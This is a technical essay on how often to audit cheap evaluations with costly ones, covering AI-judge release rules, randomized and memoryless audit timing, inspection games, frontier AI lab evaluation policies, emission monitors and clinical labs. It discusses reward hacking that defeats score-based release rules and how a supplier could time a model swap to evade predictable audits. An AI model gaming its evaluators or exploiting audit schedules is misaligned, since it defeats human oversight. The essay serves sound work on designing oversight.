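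A judge that treats the two versions differently is a worse problem, because more data don't help. Suppose a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. A judge that passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones would show a gain of 1.7 points. If the judge were three percentage points less likely to pass good replies in the new version's style, it would show a loss of 0.25 points instead. The team can correct this only with human labels for both versions.

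### Release, reject or test

Schultzberg's rule releases a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%. It rejects a change if the chance that it would help is at most 10%, and sends everything else to an A/B test. If the effects follow a joint normal distribution, a change with a measured score effect of x has an expected outcome effect of

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY/A)(x − μ_S),

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average score and outcome effects, Ω_SY is the covariance of the true effects and A is the variance of the measured score effects. In the example this becomes

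m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5),

and actual outcome effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. A score gain of 2.94 points predicts an outcome gain of 0.277 points. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10% chance that the change doesn't help.

| Measured score effect | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above +2.94 points | Release | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and +2.94 points | A/B test | 80% |
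| Below −3.02 points | Reject | 6% |

Many releases are well above the threshold, so only about 5% of them are harmful (counting any change that doesn't help as harmful). Four changes in five still need an A/B test, so the reduction in testing is modest. With an R² of 0.3, the release threshold rises to 4.84 points and the rule releases fewer than 3% of changes. With an R² of 0.9, the threshold falls to 1.85 points and the rule releases 27%.

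These figures assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg also estimated it from simulated logs, with the limit set at 5% instead of 10%. The share of harmful releases exceeded the limit for 20% of logs with 100 past changes and 6% of logs with 400.

### Harm that the remaining tests can't show

Once the team follows the rule, it A/B tests only changes with score effects between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large score gains stop leading to better outcomes, most of the harm comes from changes above that range, which the team doesn't A/B test.

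Schultzberg's Proposition A.8 states that, for any share r between 0 and 1, the scores and A/B test results could look just as they did before while a share r of the released changes is harmful. In the constructed example, everything below the release threshold stays as it was, and each change above it has an outcome effect of −1 with probability r and +1 otherwise. The team sees the scores of all changes and the outcomes of the tested ones, and neither depends on r. As with World A and World B, no test on these data can distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one, but here the drift is undetectable because of the team's own release rule.

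The proposition also shows that, if the model is right, the team can still estimate the whole relationship from the tested changes. The team can fit a line to the changes between −3.02 and +2.94 points and extend it upwards, but it has no data to show whether the relationship stays linear above +2.94.

The company would still see its overall resolution rate, which the proposition leaves out. But the average release in the example adds only 0.38 points, and a loss of that size would be hard to separate from seasonal changes or shifts in the customer mix.

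A simulation in the same paper shows how much harm can go unnoticed. The team considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, large score gains come partly from reward hacking. Each point of true score gain beyond two points then lowers the expected outcome effect by 0.08 points, while the distribution of scores stays the same.

Without audits, the team keeps releasing about 19 of the 150 changes per period, and 31% of those released are harmful, against a promised maximum of 10%. Because scores are noisy, some of the affected changes fall in the tested range and go through A/B tests. However, a monitor on those tests detected the break in only 1.7% of runs by the end of the simulation, fewer than the 4.7% of runs in which it raised a false alarm before the break.

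The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would release anyway. In the simulation, the team audited 40% of its releases and combined the results in a betting process. After an alarm, the team went back to testing every change. The table compares this plan with two others.

| Plan | Runs in which the team detected the break | Harmful releases after the break, per run |
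|---|---|---|
| No audits, with a monitor on the remaining A/B tests | 1.7% | 59 |
| 40% of releases audited, results used only to re-estimate the relationship | No alarm used | 31 |
| 40% of releases audited, with an alarm | 96% | 23 |

The alarm detected the break after a median delay of 3.5 periods, and 2.5% of runs had a false alarm before the break. Re-estimating the relationship reduced the number of harmful releases because the team released less, but the share of releases that were harmful rose to 36%. After the break, even the most favourable score carried a 21% chance of harm, so no threshold could have kept the harmful share to the promised 10%.

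This kind of audit doesn't delay a release, because the team gives the new version to most users and keeps only a small group on the old one for comparison. An uneven split does need more users than an even one to reach the same precision.

The number of audits is a bigger obstacle for small teams. The simulated team audits 40% of its 19 releases, or seven or eight per period, so the median detection took about 27 audits. The simulation's settings imply that the break lowers the average outcome effect of a release from 0.38 to about 0.10 points, which is still positive, and individual results vary by more than that drop. A team with a tenth as many changes would need about 35 periods to collect 27 audits at the same rate, or 14 if it audited every release.

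The team must choose the audited releases at random, or the results won't represent the unaudited releases. But audits of large score gains are especially useful for estimating the line. A release whose score effect is four points from the average of the tested changes provides 16 times as much information about the slope as one that is one point away.

Schultzberg does not say which audit rate is best. Any rate above zero gives the team some evidence about its releases, so the rate mainly determines how soon the team notices a problem. To set the rate by the same reasoning as the square-root rule, the team would have to guess how often such breaks occur and how much a harmful release costs.

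### When the rule should release nothing

The study's only real data come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. Schultzberg selected 183 headline changes and had GPT-4o-mini rate each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After the correction for noise, R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a score gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test. This was the right decision because the score predicted almost nothing. The result is weak evidence about judges in general, because a headline can attract clicks by being unclear.

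The rule is more dangerous when a score seems to predict outcomes but doesn't. The next table shows the results of simulations in which one assumption at a time was wrong, with 200 past changes and a limit of 10%.

| What is wrong | Estimated R² (true value) | Changes released | Harmful share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 (0.60) | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.34 (0.60) | 4.1% | 2.2% |
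| Errors in score and outcome have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.98 (0.60) | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a different, weaker relationship | 0.34 (0.33) | 3.9% | 26.2% |

Understated errors only make the rule too cautious, but correlated errors make it too bold. A team can easily cause correlated errors by having the judge grade the same conversations that the A/B test measures. The last case is the worst because the average relationship is wrong for both groups of changes, even though the estimate of R² is nearly right. If the team can't tell which changes belong to which group, it may not notice the problem until it audits its releases.

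When a team knows that its changes are of different kinds, it should estimate a separate relationship for each. Schultzberg simulated changes resembling small prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and others resembling model replacements, with an R² of 0.02. The combined data had an R² of 0.27. A rule based on the combined data, with a limit of 5%, released about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6% of those releases were harmful. A rule for model replacements alone would have required a score gain of 13.5 points and sent all of them to A/B tests.

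The log of past changes can also be biased. Many teams run an A/B test only after a change has passed some informal offline check, so the log leaves out changes with low scores. In one example, the correction for noise then subtracts more variance than the remaining data contain, and the estimated R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team can fix the estimate if it still knows what the old check was.

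### Google's audits of its own A/B tests

An A/B test can itself be the cheap evaluation if a company cares about effects that take longer to appear than the test lasts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search-ads group dealt with this problem. Showing more ads can raise revenue during a short test, but over the following months users may learn to ignore them.

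To measure that learning, Google showed a changed version to the same group of users for about three months. It then gave this group and a control group identical treatment. Any remaining difference had to come from the users' earlier experience.

This result arrives only at the end, so Google also drew a new second group each day from users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the changed one. On any given day, both groups saw the same thing and differed only in their past exposure, so comparing them showed the change in users' behaviour as it happened.

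These audits led to different decisions. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The group also used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the paper on this work, attributes users' willingness to click mainly to the quality of the ads they have already seen, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they lead to.

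The predictions worked for a fairly large class of changes to which ads appear and how many, but changes to the page's design were much harder to predict, so one relationship did not cover both kinds of change. The model also had few data points, because each required a study of several months, and some came from very similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that a team can seriously overstate a model's accuracy by testing it on changes that closely resemble those it learned from.

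### Audits that someone can predict

Accidental faults occur regardless of the audit schedule, but people can respond to both the schedule and the release rule. Under Schultzberg's rule, the risk is 10% at the release threshold and lower above it. If developers keep adjusting each change until its score just passes, their releases cluster near the threshold, where the risk is highest.

Suppose the coding agent comes from an outside supplier that could save money by using a weaker model when nobody is checking. If audits take place every T days and reviewers grade only the work done that day, the supplier can switch to the weaker model the day after one audit and back the day before the next without any audit detecting it.

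The alternative is *memoryless* timing, in which every day has the same chance of an audit, 1/T, no matter when the last one took place. The average wait from any day is T, and the chance of an audit within the next s days is about

1 − e^(−s/T).

A compromise is to divide the calendar into periods of T days and choose one random day in each. The table compares the three plans for T = 60.

| | Fixed, every 60 days | One random day in each 60-day period | Memoryless, every 60 days on average |
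|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait after an accidental break | 30 days | 35 days | 60 days |
| Time that the supplier can know is safe | 60 days after every audit | The rest of the period after an audit | None |
| Chance of an audit in the 30 days after the last one | 0% | 12.5% | 39% |

Memoryless timing is expensive if nobody is trying to exploit the schedule. In the coding example, with audits that detect every break, it lengthens the average wait between a break and the next audit. Compared with evenly spaced audits, this shortens the best average interval from 63 days to 45 and raises the total cost from $632 to $894 a day. Auditing on one random day per period costs $683 a day at its best setting, but a supplier that notices an early audit can relax until the period ends.

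Memoryless plans are also awkward to staff. *Statistical Constraints (2014)* describes one way to plan them for a team of five inspectors. The method rejects any plan in which the gaps between inspections at a site fail a statistical test for memoryless timing.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) derives the best timing for a regulator that inspects firms whose quality changes over time. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. If it mainly wants to keep firms making an effort, it should inspect at random with a constant probability, because a firm that knows the date can improve just in time. When both matter, it should wait a fixed time after each firm's inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the others at random.

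Good evidence shows that people exploit predictable schedules. Some US air monitors run only once every three, six or 12 days, on a predictable schedule (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air quality across the six-day cycle and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the limits.

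Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that the inspector general found worse air during offline periods at nearly 36% of the part-time sites. This is weaker evidence than the satellite study because some sites would by chance have worse air during those periods.

More frequent checks can increase evasion if they are predictable. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation (2018)* reports a field experiment in which inspectors visited market stalls to look for illegal sales of hake. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule, because the pattern was easy to learn.

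### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied inspections since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing and environmental surveillance. Unlike ordinary statistical tests, these games involve an opponent who has an interest in the result and chooses whether and when to break the rules.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can make a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version in which the other side can count the inspections.

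Suppose the coding team can run six audits in 12 months, at most one a month, and the supplier wants to cheat in one of those months. The supplier gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it stays honest. If the team audits every second month, the supplier cheats in a month between audits and gains 1. If the team picks six of the 12 months at random, the supplier can wait until all six audits are over. Half the time, at least one month remains in which it can cheat undetected, so its expected gain is 0.5.

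The team can do better by saving some audits for later. With n months and m audits left, von Stengel's formula gives the best probability of an audit in the current month as

p = W(n − 1, m − 1) / W(n, m),

where W(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m months out of n. In the first month this is 1,024/2,510, or 41%, instead of 50%. If the team ever has as many audits left as months, it audits every month. Against this plan the supplier's expected gain is at most 0.18, which is also the chance that the team uses up its audits before the last month.

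The same probabilities remain best if the supplier wants to cheat several times or gains more from some violations than from others. Von Stengel also shows that the inspector benefits from committing to the plan openly. The supplier then has no reason to cheat while any inspections remain. The team can therefore publish the probabilities, as long as it keeps the draws secret.

In Dresher's game, the inspector's loss doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study a game in which the loss grows with the time from violation to detection. The inspector can make one surprise inspection during the period, and another inspection always takes place at the end. No fixed date for the surprise inspection can be best, because the other side would wait until just after it to commit a violation.

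If inspections never make mistakes, Diamond's solution gives the best timing for a surprise inspection between two scheduled ones. The inspection's probability density is 1/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the period that has passed, up to s = 0.63. The expected undetected time is then 1/e of the period, or 37%, compared with 50% if the extra inspection always comes halfway through. For a team with scheduled audits 120 days apart, one surprise audit timed this way would limit the supplier to an average of 44 undetected days instead of 60.

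A team that stores the agent's work has a simpler defence, which is to have reviewers grade 250 random tasks from the whole 60 days since the last audit. The supplier then can't evade the audit by behaving well on the day. Suppose it uses the weaker model on half the days, and the judge becomes ten points too lenient on those days. The average shift is five points, which the audit has about 80% power to detect. The supplier may still have weeks before anyone checks, but it can't remove the earlier work from the team's records.

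A team can't run an A/B test retroactively, because it has to keep some users on the old version from the moment of release. It should therefore choose which releases to audit at random, after the decision to release is final but before rollout begins, so that developers can't take extra care with the audited ones. If the team audits 40% of releases, the chance that it audits none of five harmful ones is about 8%.

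## Audit schedules in use

Frontier AI developers, teams that build AI products, power stations and clinical laboratories all run a cheap check routinely and an expensive one less often. Their schedules are public, but a calculation of how much harm a given interval between expensive checks allows is available only for the laboratories.

### Frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable models want to know whether a new version has crossed a danger level, such as being able to help amateurs make a biological weapon. Their cheap evaluation is mostly automated tests, and their full evaluation adds work by experts. Assessments go out of date mainly because the model changes.

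Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates a light check from a full assessment. After each round of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one), Google checks whether the new version is much more capable than the last one it fully assessed. This light check uses the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and sometimes short versions of the danger tests. Google runs the full assessment before a new model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if capabilities have clearly grown and the growth could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

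The framework sets no maximum time between full assessments. Instead, Google defines an alert threshold for each critical danger level. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes this threshold as marginally below the danger level. A model that reaches the threshold should still be below the danger level, but might reach that level before the next full assessment. Experts then judge how close the model is and plan a response, usually stronger safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the danger level, they may move the threshold. Google may also test more often if progress speeds up, but it does not say how much faster progress would have to be. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September.

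This design, like audits that run only after a signal, can miss a version that becomes more dangerous without doing much better on the light check. Monitoring after release might still catch that version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Between reports, it separately analyses any new public model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, it analyses that model within 30 days. The policy doesn't specify the tests used to make these judgments, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to do so. Anthropic still listed this version, 3.4, as current on December 2, 2026.

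A bad finding doesn't automatically stop a release. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Each report also reviews whether decisions about internal deployments since the previous report still seem reasonable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated "scalable evaluations" for frequent testing and expert-led "deep dives" for stronger evidence. OpenAI sets thresholds for the automated tests in advance, and when a model reaches one, an internal advisory group can recommend safeguards or ask for a deep dive. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the deep dives are less frequent, but the framework doesn't set an interval for them.

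OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, which requires stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already revising the framework by then.

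All three companies have also signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. Signatories run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, based on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if something materially undermines their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. A company can skip this update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, so the six-month schedule gives little protection against a change the company hasn't noticed.

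### Compute triggers and a missed deadline

Earlier schedules used *effective compute*, training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase, and Google's used a sixfold increase. By March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments, with the comprehensive assessment following a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. The companies have since dropped these multiples.

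Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Under the fourfold rule, a model just below the warning level at one test could have four times the effective compute at the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger level. However, in October 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

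Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the quality of the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Doubling the interval between evaluations from three months to six is worthwhile only if the evaluations become much better at catching problems. By the earlier formula for audits that miss breaks, the average delay is T(1/p − 1/2), where T is the interval and p is the chance that an evaluation catches a problem. An evaluation every six months that catches every problem therefore has the same average delay as one every three months that catches two thirds of them. If the three-month evaluations already caught more than two thirds, doubling the interval would slow detection even if the new evaluations missed nothing.

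*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies of nine of the 12 developers it names include commitments on evaluation frequency. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists factors that affect evaluation timing, including planned increases in model size and whether a company could reverse a release. Neither the three companies' current policies nor the EU code contains a calculation that turns such factors into an interval between evaluations.

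The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how long a lapse can last despite such reviews. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the filters were off for 11 months, which works out at about 400,000 chats a day. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict in its February report. An 11-month lapse that came to light in August must have begun before February, so at least one full review apparently missed it.

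### AI product teams

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to AI product teams, recommend on hamel.dev that teams read at least 100 fresh *traces* (full records of single interactions) every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between these reviews. The cheap evaluation here is the team's automated monitoring, and the full audit is a person reading the traces.

In practical guidance on audit intervals, a new system needs weekly analysis until the team stops finding new kinds of failure, while a mature one may need it only monthly. A team should also do a full review after an incident, a rise in complaints, a shift in its metrics, or a major change such as a new model or prompt. The guidance doesn't derive these intervals or set a rule for what to do with past outputs after a bad review.

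The weekly traces should be mostly outliers, such as very long conversations or ones the monitor has flagged. Sampling this way is sensible for finding new failures, but it can't show how common they are.

A random sample of 100 traces is reasonable for finding failures. A type of failure that affects 3% of interactions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 traces, compared with 37% in 15. The same sample is much worse at detecting drift in a judge. In the coding example, it has only about a 48% chance of detecting a five-point shift.

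The shorter interval makes up for some of this. Including the $6,000 per audit for setup and false alarms, 100 reviews every four weeks would cost the coding team about $950 a day in audits and undetected drift, compared with $883 for the best plan with 250 reviews. Doing 100 reviews every two weeks would raise the total to about $1,220 a day. Auditing every four weeks, the slower end of the practitioners' range, is therefore close to optimal in this example, though the best schedule would be different for a team with cheaper reviews or costlier failures.

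### Emission monitors in smokestacks

Many US power stations and factories measure their pollution with instruments that continuously sample the gas in the smokestack. The instrument's reading corresponds to the cheap evaluation. The full audit is a *relative accuracy test*, in which a crew measures the same gas at the same time with an official reference method, in at least nine runs.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets audit schedules for emission monitors in two sets of rules. Appendix F of 40 CFR Part 60 covers monitors that show whether a plant meets an emission standard, and Appendix B of Part 75 covers those used in emissions-trading programmes.

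| Check | What the operator does | Part 60 | Part 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Feeds the monitor gas of two known concentrations | Daily | Daily |
| Quarterly audit | Usually tests it with gas at two or three known concentrations | Three quarters in four | Each quarter with enough operating hours |
| Relative accuracy test | Compares it with the reference method | Yearly | Half-yearly, or yearly after a good result |

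The known gases work like an anchor set. They can reveal a change in the instrument, but the operator needs the reference method to detect that the instrument is sampling an unrepresentative part of the stack.

The score in a relative accuracy test is

RA = (|d̄| + t · s_d/√n) / r̄,

where d̄ is the average gap between the reference method and the monitor, s_d the standard deviation of the gaps, n the number of runs and r̄ the average reference reading. The factor t comes from the usual 95% confidence interval. Sampling error therefore counts against the operator, whereas in the audits described so far the team raises an alarm only if the evidence of drift is strong enough. An operator can't pass by running a test too noisy to find anything.

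Under Part 75, a monitor for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides normally passes with a score of 10% or less. A score of 7.5% or less lengthens the interval between audits from two operating quarters to four under the rule's "frequency incentive system".

The first audit in the coding example would score about 8.7%, given a gap of two points, a sampling error margin of 3.9 points, and reviewers who accepted 68% of the work. The judge would pass but need another audit in six months. With 500 items and the same gap, the score would fall to about 7.0% and the next audit would be due in a year. The team could review 250 items twice a year or 500 once for the same money.

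Lengthening the interval after a good score makes sense if monitors drift slowly, because an accurate one will take longer to drift far enough to fail. It makes less sense for sudden breaks, since a monitor can fail the day after an excellent test. The daily calibrations give some protection against that. The rules themselves don't contain a calculation for the half-yearly or yearly interval, or for the 7.5% limit.

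### What happens to emission data after a failure

In Part 60, a monitor is *out of control* if its calibration error exceeds four times the drift specification in a single check, or two times the specification on five days in a row. After a single error above the higher limit, the operator must discard the data back to the previous daily check, but after five days above the lower limit, the data are invalid only from the fifth check onwards.

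A failed quarterly audit or accuracy test affects only later data. The monitor is considered out of control from the end of the failed test until it passes another. A monitor could therefore read too low for months and its data from that time would still count, provided it passed its calibrations. If the audits show excessive errors two quarters in a row, the operator must change its quality-control procedures or repair or replace the monitor.

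Part 75 adds a financial reason to repair a monitor quickly, since plants need an emission allowance for each ton they report. Operators must replace missing readings with estimates, which become less favourable as more data is lost. If a monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the estimate for a short gap is the average of the readings on either side. If it has worked less than 80% of the time, the operator must assume the highest concentration the plant could produce.

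Part 75 also deals with a monitor that passes the accuracy test but reads systematically low. The operator multiplies its later readings by

1 + |d̄| / m̄,

where m̄ is the monitor's average reading during the test. The correction stays in use until the next test. The rule makes no such correction when a monitor reads too high.

### Clinical laboratories

A clinical laboratory's analyser may measure hundreds of blood samples a day. Staff check it by running *control samples* whose concentrations they already know. US rules in 42 CFR Part 493 normally require two controls at different concentrations on each day of patient testing. A laboratory can run them less often if it follows the manufacturer's instructions and has a risk assessment that supports doing so.

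Parvin (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of the Frequency of Quality Control Testing on the Quality of Reported Patient Results*, argues for setting the frequency by the harm to patients. The measure is the expected number of extra unreliable results that a laboratory releases between the start of a fault and its detection. In a simple version of the model, this is

E = ΔP · N · (1/p − 1/2).

Here N is the number of patient samples between control runs, and p is the chance that one run detects the fault. ΔP is the increase in the chance that a patient's result is wrong by more than doctors can tolerate. The last factor also appears in the formula for audits that miss breaks.

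Suppose a fault makes 10% more results unreliable, each control run has a 50% chance of detecting it, and there are 200 patient samples between runs. The laboratory would release an average of 0.1 × 200 × 1.5 = 30 extra unreliable results. To keep that average to ten, it would need to run controls about every 67 samples.

In this calculation, the laboratory decides how much harm it would accept from a single fault and works backwards to the interval between checks. Unlike the square-root rule, it doesn't use the cost of a check or the frequency of faults. This makes it useful for a team that can't estimate that frequency, but it can lead to expensive checks for a fault that almost never happens.

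### Looking back to the last good control

When a control fails, Part 493 requires the laboratory to check all patient results since the last acceptable run to see whether the fault affected them. Staff can retest stored samples and correct results that doctors may already have used. Some laboratories hold results until the next control passes, which avoids corrections but delays every result.

The look-back misses any unreliable results from before the last acceptable run. There will be some if that run took place after the fault began and failed to detect it. The expected number is

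ΔP · N · (1/p − 3/2 + p/2).

The next table shows the results of both formulas for a hypothetical analyser that tests 200 patient samples between control runs. Staff investigate if either of two controls is more than three standard deviations from its known value, and a patient's result counts as unreliable if it is wrong by more than four standard deviations.

| Size of fault, in standard deviations | Chance that one control run detects it | Extra unreliable results before detection | Of these, missed by the look-back |
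|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 29% | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 75% | 26 | 7 |
| 4 | 97% | 53 | 1 |

The largest fault produces the most unreliable results, but the laboratory can correct nearly all of them. A medium-sized fault does the most lasting damage because it harms a fair number of patients and often gets past the controls. The laboratory doesn't know how large a fault will be, so it can choose N to keep the worst case acceptable. To keep missed results below five for any fault size, it would need controls about every 100 samples.

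### Comparing the schedules

| | Stated reason for the interval | Changes to the interval | Look-back after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Quality of the evaluations (Anthropic in 2024) | Extra assessments after capability gains; Google may test more often if progress speeds up | Anthropic reviews internal deployments since its last report |
| AI product teams | Practical experience | Weekly for new systems, monthly for mature ones, and after incidents | No set rule |
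| Emission monitors | Longer interval as a reward for accuracy | Half-yearly to yearly after a good score under Part 75 | To the previous check after one very large calibration error; otherwise none |
| Clinical laboratories | Unreliable results per fault, in Parvin's model | Fewer controls if a risk assessment supports it | To the last acceptable run |

An interval can be right even if no calculation has been published to support it. If the best interval for Anthropic's reports were anywhere between three and six months, the square-root rule implies that choosing either three or six months would cost at most 25% more than the minimum. But outsiders can't check whether the best interval is in that range, because Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how quickly its risk assessments go out of date.

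Product teams would gain most from the laboratories' look-back rule because they usually store their systems' outputs. A software team can have people review last month's code, whereas a power station can't go back and measure last month's smoke with the reference method.

### Look-back in the coding example

Suppose the coding team audits 250 items every 60 days and an audit fails. The agent has completed 60,000 tasks since the last clean audit, and the judge has passed about 42,000 of them. If the team evaluates each audit separately, Parvin's formula estimates how many extra bad results the judge passed.

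| Shift towards leniency | Power of one audit | Extra bad results before the alarm | Of these, before the last clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 26% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 80% | 2,250 | 450 |
| 10 points | 99% | 3,000 | 20 |

For a five-point shift, reviewing results back to the last clean audit covers 80% of the damage, and going back one more audit covers 96%. For a two-point shift, reviewing back to the last clean audit covers only about a quarter, because the previous audits probably missed the shift too. The team can safely stop at a clean audit only if that audit had enough power to detect the shift they have now found.

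In this example, reviewing everything would cost far more than it saves. Human review of the 42,000 passed results would cost $3.36 million and find about 1,800 more bad ones, or almost $1,900 for each, while a bad result costs only $40 to fix later.

The team could instead repair the judge and have it regrade the stored results, which would cost about $70 at the price of Li's stronger judge, or somewhat more for long pieces of code. If a tenth of the passes turned into fails by chance and the repaired judge caught all the extra bad results, reviewers would have about 6,000 items to check instead of 42,000. Their review would still cost $480,000, or about $270 for each extra bad result, which would make sense for code that handles payments or customer data but not for the agent's ordinary work.

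The team can narrow the search further by finding out when the judge broke. It may find a likely date in its own change log or the vendor's. If not, reviewers can grade 250 stored tasks from the middle of the 60 days for $20,000. About 40% of the time, they will find that the judge was still working then, and the team can skip the first 30 days, saving around 2,100 reviews, or $168,000.
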